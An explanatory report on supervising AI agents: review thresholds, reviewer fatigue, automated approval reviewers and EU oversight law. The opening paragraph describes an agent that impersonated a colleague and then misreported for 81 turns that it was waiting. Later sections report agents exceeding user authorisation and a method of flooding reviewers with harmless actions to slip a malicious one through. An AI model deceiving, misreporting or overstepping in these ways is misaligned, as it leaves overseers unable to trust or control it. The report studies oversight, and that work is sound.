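In one example from outside the 95 runs, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who checked on it during those turns would have seen nothing alarming.

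In 72 percent of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the log might have done better. But all of these runs failed, so the study doesn't measure how often similar evidence appears in successful runs, where it would be a false alarm. In addition, an AI model annotated the runs, and it rated its confidence as medium for more than half of them.

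### How far agents run between checks

Organisations that build agents often limit how many steps they can take before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of agent builders conducted between July and October 2025. Of 60 systems in use or on trial, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. The builders said they set these limits deliberately, partly because agents' planning was unpredictable.

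These figures are more than a year old, and agents can now work alone for much longer. The researchers also recruited respondents largely through their own events and professional networks. Finally, the number of steps is a poor measure of risk, since one command that deletes a database can do more harm than ten steps of reading files.

In the same survey, 74 percent of 31 respondents relied on people to check agents' output. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a second AI model to score each answer. They sent low-scoring answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest, which can reveal errors that the second model misses.

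More recent evidence comes from single companies. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), an October case study of agents that write banking software, reports that people stepped in an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of 2. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a November study of one software organisation, asked ten people whether their agents could act and under what control. Three said the agent needed approval, one said it acted unsupervised, two said it didn't act, and four weren't sure. Ten answers are too few to establish a rate, but the four who weren't sure are unlikely to have been supervising their agents closely.

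### How much review does an agent need?

If an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, people can review only the doubtful cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review this saves, using 750 cases from clinical audits. In each case, an agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Under the rule they evaluated, a case goes to a human reviewer if the agent's confidence is below a set threshold. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

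(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

The target was 76 percent. Each threshold was set on half of the cases and tested on the other half. The table compares two models that were almost equally accurate on their own.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
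| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human work because its confidence predicts its errors less accurately. Both arrangements end up well above the 76 percent target because Chatrath and colleagues required the lower end of a confidence interval to reach it.

Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet Qwen needed review in 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax in 33.9 percent. The exact size of this gap deserves little weight, because some models' confidence scores take only a few distinct values, so the nearest usable threshold can send more cases to review than necessary.

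The calculation also leaves out the overseer's attention. Chatrath and colleagues did not have people review the cases, but assumed that reviewers succeed 90 percent of the time, however many cases they get. If reviewers become less careful as they get more cases, GPT-5.4's arrangement would fail first, because it sends them more cases and needs them to succeed more often.

### A reviewer who wears out

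Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of escalations. An AI model scores each action that a coding agent proposes, and the actions with the highest risk scores go to the reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a capacity of C escalations. After that, on escalation number ℓ,

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never less than 0.2

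With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 escalations but only one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions helps only because the risk scores are informative. With a capacity of 25, the formula makes 80 escalations (64 percent of the 125 actions) equivalent to about 52 perfect reviews, and 125 escalations equivalent to about 61. Escalating everything therefore yields more effective review in total, but much of it goes to safe actions. If the scores were random, escalating everything would be best.

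These results come from a simulation that uses 125 actions Turan labelled by hand and a fatigue curve Turan assumed. About two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The labels are also debatable, because when Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately. The simulation therefore supports the claim that too much escalation can make oversight worse, but it doesn't show how much escalation is right for a real team.

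An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, if the system escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. If it escalates only 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

Turan leaves a study of real reviewers to future work, but Anthropic reported something close to one in August 2026. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Even the fresh testers did worse than Turan's reviewer did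 when most fatigued.

The decline might have causes other than fatigue. Testers who had seen 50 harmless requests had good reason to expect another, as clinicians do when most alerts prove useless. The testers who got that far may also have been the fastest clickers. They were working in a test environment, with none of their own code or data at risk, so a rationally inattentive tester would barely have read the requests. Developers with a live database to protect would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much.

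### Screens that follow the agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* attributes poor oversight largely to design. According to the paper, developers build agents to display their own processing and judge them by speed, accuracy and throughput, with little thought for what a supervisor needs to know. Users have to do their own work, grant permissions, check each step and foresee its consequences, while plans, tool calls and pages of the model's reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them. Users may be unable to tell from the screen even something as simple as why the agent changed its plan.

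In rational inattention terms, such a display raises the price of attention, λ, because the user has to search for the few facts that matter. The paper adds that λ can also rise over time, because people who hand work to an agent get less practice at it and may lose the skill they need to check the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

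The paper recommends deliberate pauses, displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done, and training to recognise fatigue. Employers could also rotate reviewers and have them keep practising the work themselves. A clearer display should help whatever the cause of inattention. Deliberate pauses are more doubtful because they use attention on every case, and people can learn to click through them as easily as permission requests.

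The claim about skills is plausible but less well supported. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people who use AI to write or answer questions. The evidence on agents is recent and consists partly of users' own accounts.

### Letting software handle routine approvals

The simplest argument for automated reviewers is that people can't keep up with AI output. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly. If automated reviewers handled routine cases, people would have more time for the rest.

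OpenAI's Codex now offers such a reviewer. The main agent works inside a restricted area of the computer and must request approval to act outside it. A second agent can decide these requests in place of the user. If it refuses one, the main agent must find a safer method or stop and ask. In a sample of its internal use from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests. Counting actions that needed no request, 99.93 percent went ahead. These figures measure how rarely the reviewer blocks an action. OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety separately, on partly synthetic cases.

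Anthropic has published more about what its own reviewer misses. Its fast filter checks each action that the basic rules don't already allow and blocks anything doubtful. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Both receive the user's request and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be misleadingly persuasive.

| Anthropic's tests, March 2026 | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
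|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but more than doubles the misses. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, so the true rate could easily be from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

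In the August experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, so adding a person as careless as the testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers did worse on the commands that the software missed, refusing 5 percent of them compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

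Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

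The reviewing software does much worse on ambiguous requests. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous permission scenarios. Many risky changes never reached it, because the system allows edits to files within a project without review. The test provides little evidence about the miss rate in ordinary work, where most requests are clearer.

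Together, these results support automated review for routine actions, at least for users who would otherwise approve almost everything, but not for the hardest cases. Ideally, the software would settle the clear cases and send the ambiguous ones to a person, but when it misclassifies an ambiguous action as safe, nobody gets to judge it. Anthropic warns that the system is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who follow that advice have to decide for themselves which actions are high-stakes, because the software won't always flag them.

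### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. An agent that writes ordinary software would not usually count as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the oversight required by Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system.

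The Act as passed in 2024 was to apply these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date when Article 14 starts to apply may therefore have changed.

Article 14 does not specify how many systems one person may oversee, how many decisions they may face in an hour, or how long they should have for each. An employer could give one person 500 decisions a day and still show that the person is trained and has a working stop button. Alarm standards for control rooms are much more specific, with a target of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. Gaube and colleagues include time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the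 power to prevent harm.

A numerical limit would be hard to write, because a decision can take ten seconds or an hour. Regulators could instead require employers to test how many inserted errors their overseers catch at a normal workload.

### The numbers nobody publishes

Whether a person should review an agent's action depends on the probability that the action is harmful (p), the loss if it goes ahead (L) and the time a proper review takes. Developers publish approval rates, step counts and the share of cases sent for review, but we can't calculate p, L or the review time from these figures.

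The approval rate depends on users' attention as well as on p. The automated reviewers' refusals include false alarms and don't count the violations the reviewers missed. Anthropic's 52 real cases show that agents overstep, but not how many actions they took per case.

This example shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose an automated reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic reported in March 2026, and a person can then check the actions it allows. The person's time costs $90 an hour, and a check always catches any remaining danger. The last two columns give the smallest loss that would justify a check, ignoring the cost of stepping in.

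| Harmful actions before automated review | Harmful actions among those allowed | A look takes 10 seconds | A look takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 580 | $145 | $8,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,900 | $1,500 | $88,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 59,000 | $15,000 | $880,000 |

The potential damage that justifies checking an action can be a few hundred dollars or close to a million, depending on p and the reviewing time. A single policy for all actions will therefore waste attention on some and neglect others.

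Developers could measure much of this. Their software could record how long each request stays on the screen before the user answers, although that would include time spent away from the desk. Experts could help estimate p by examining a random sample of the actions that users or automated reviewers allowed. The loss is harder to estimate, because the worst incidents are rare and the same command can be harmless in a test folder but disastrous in a live database. The company that owns the database can estimate that loss better than the agent's developer can.
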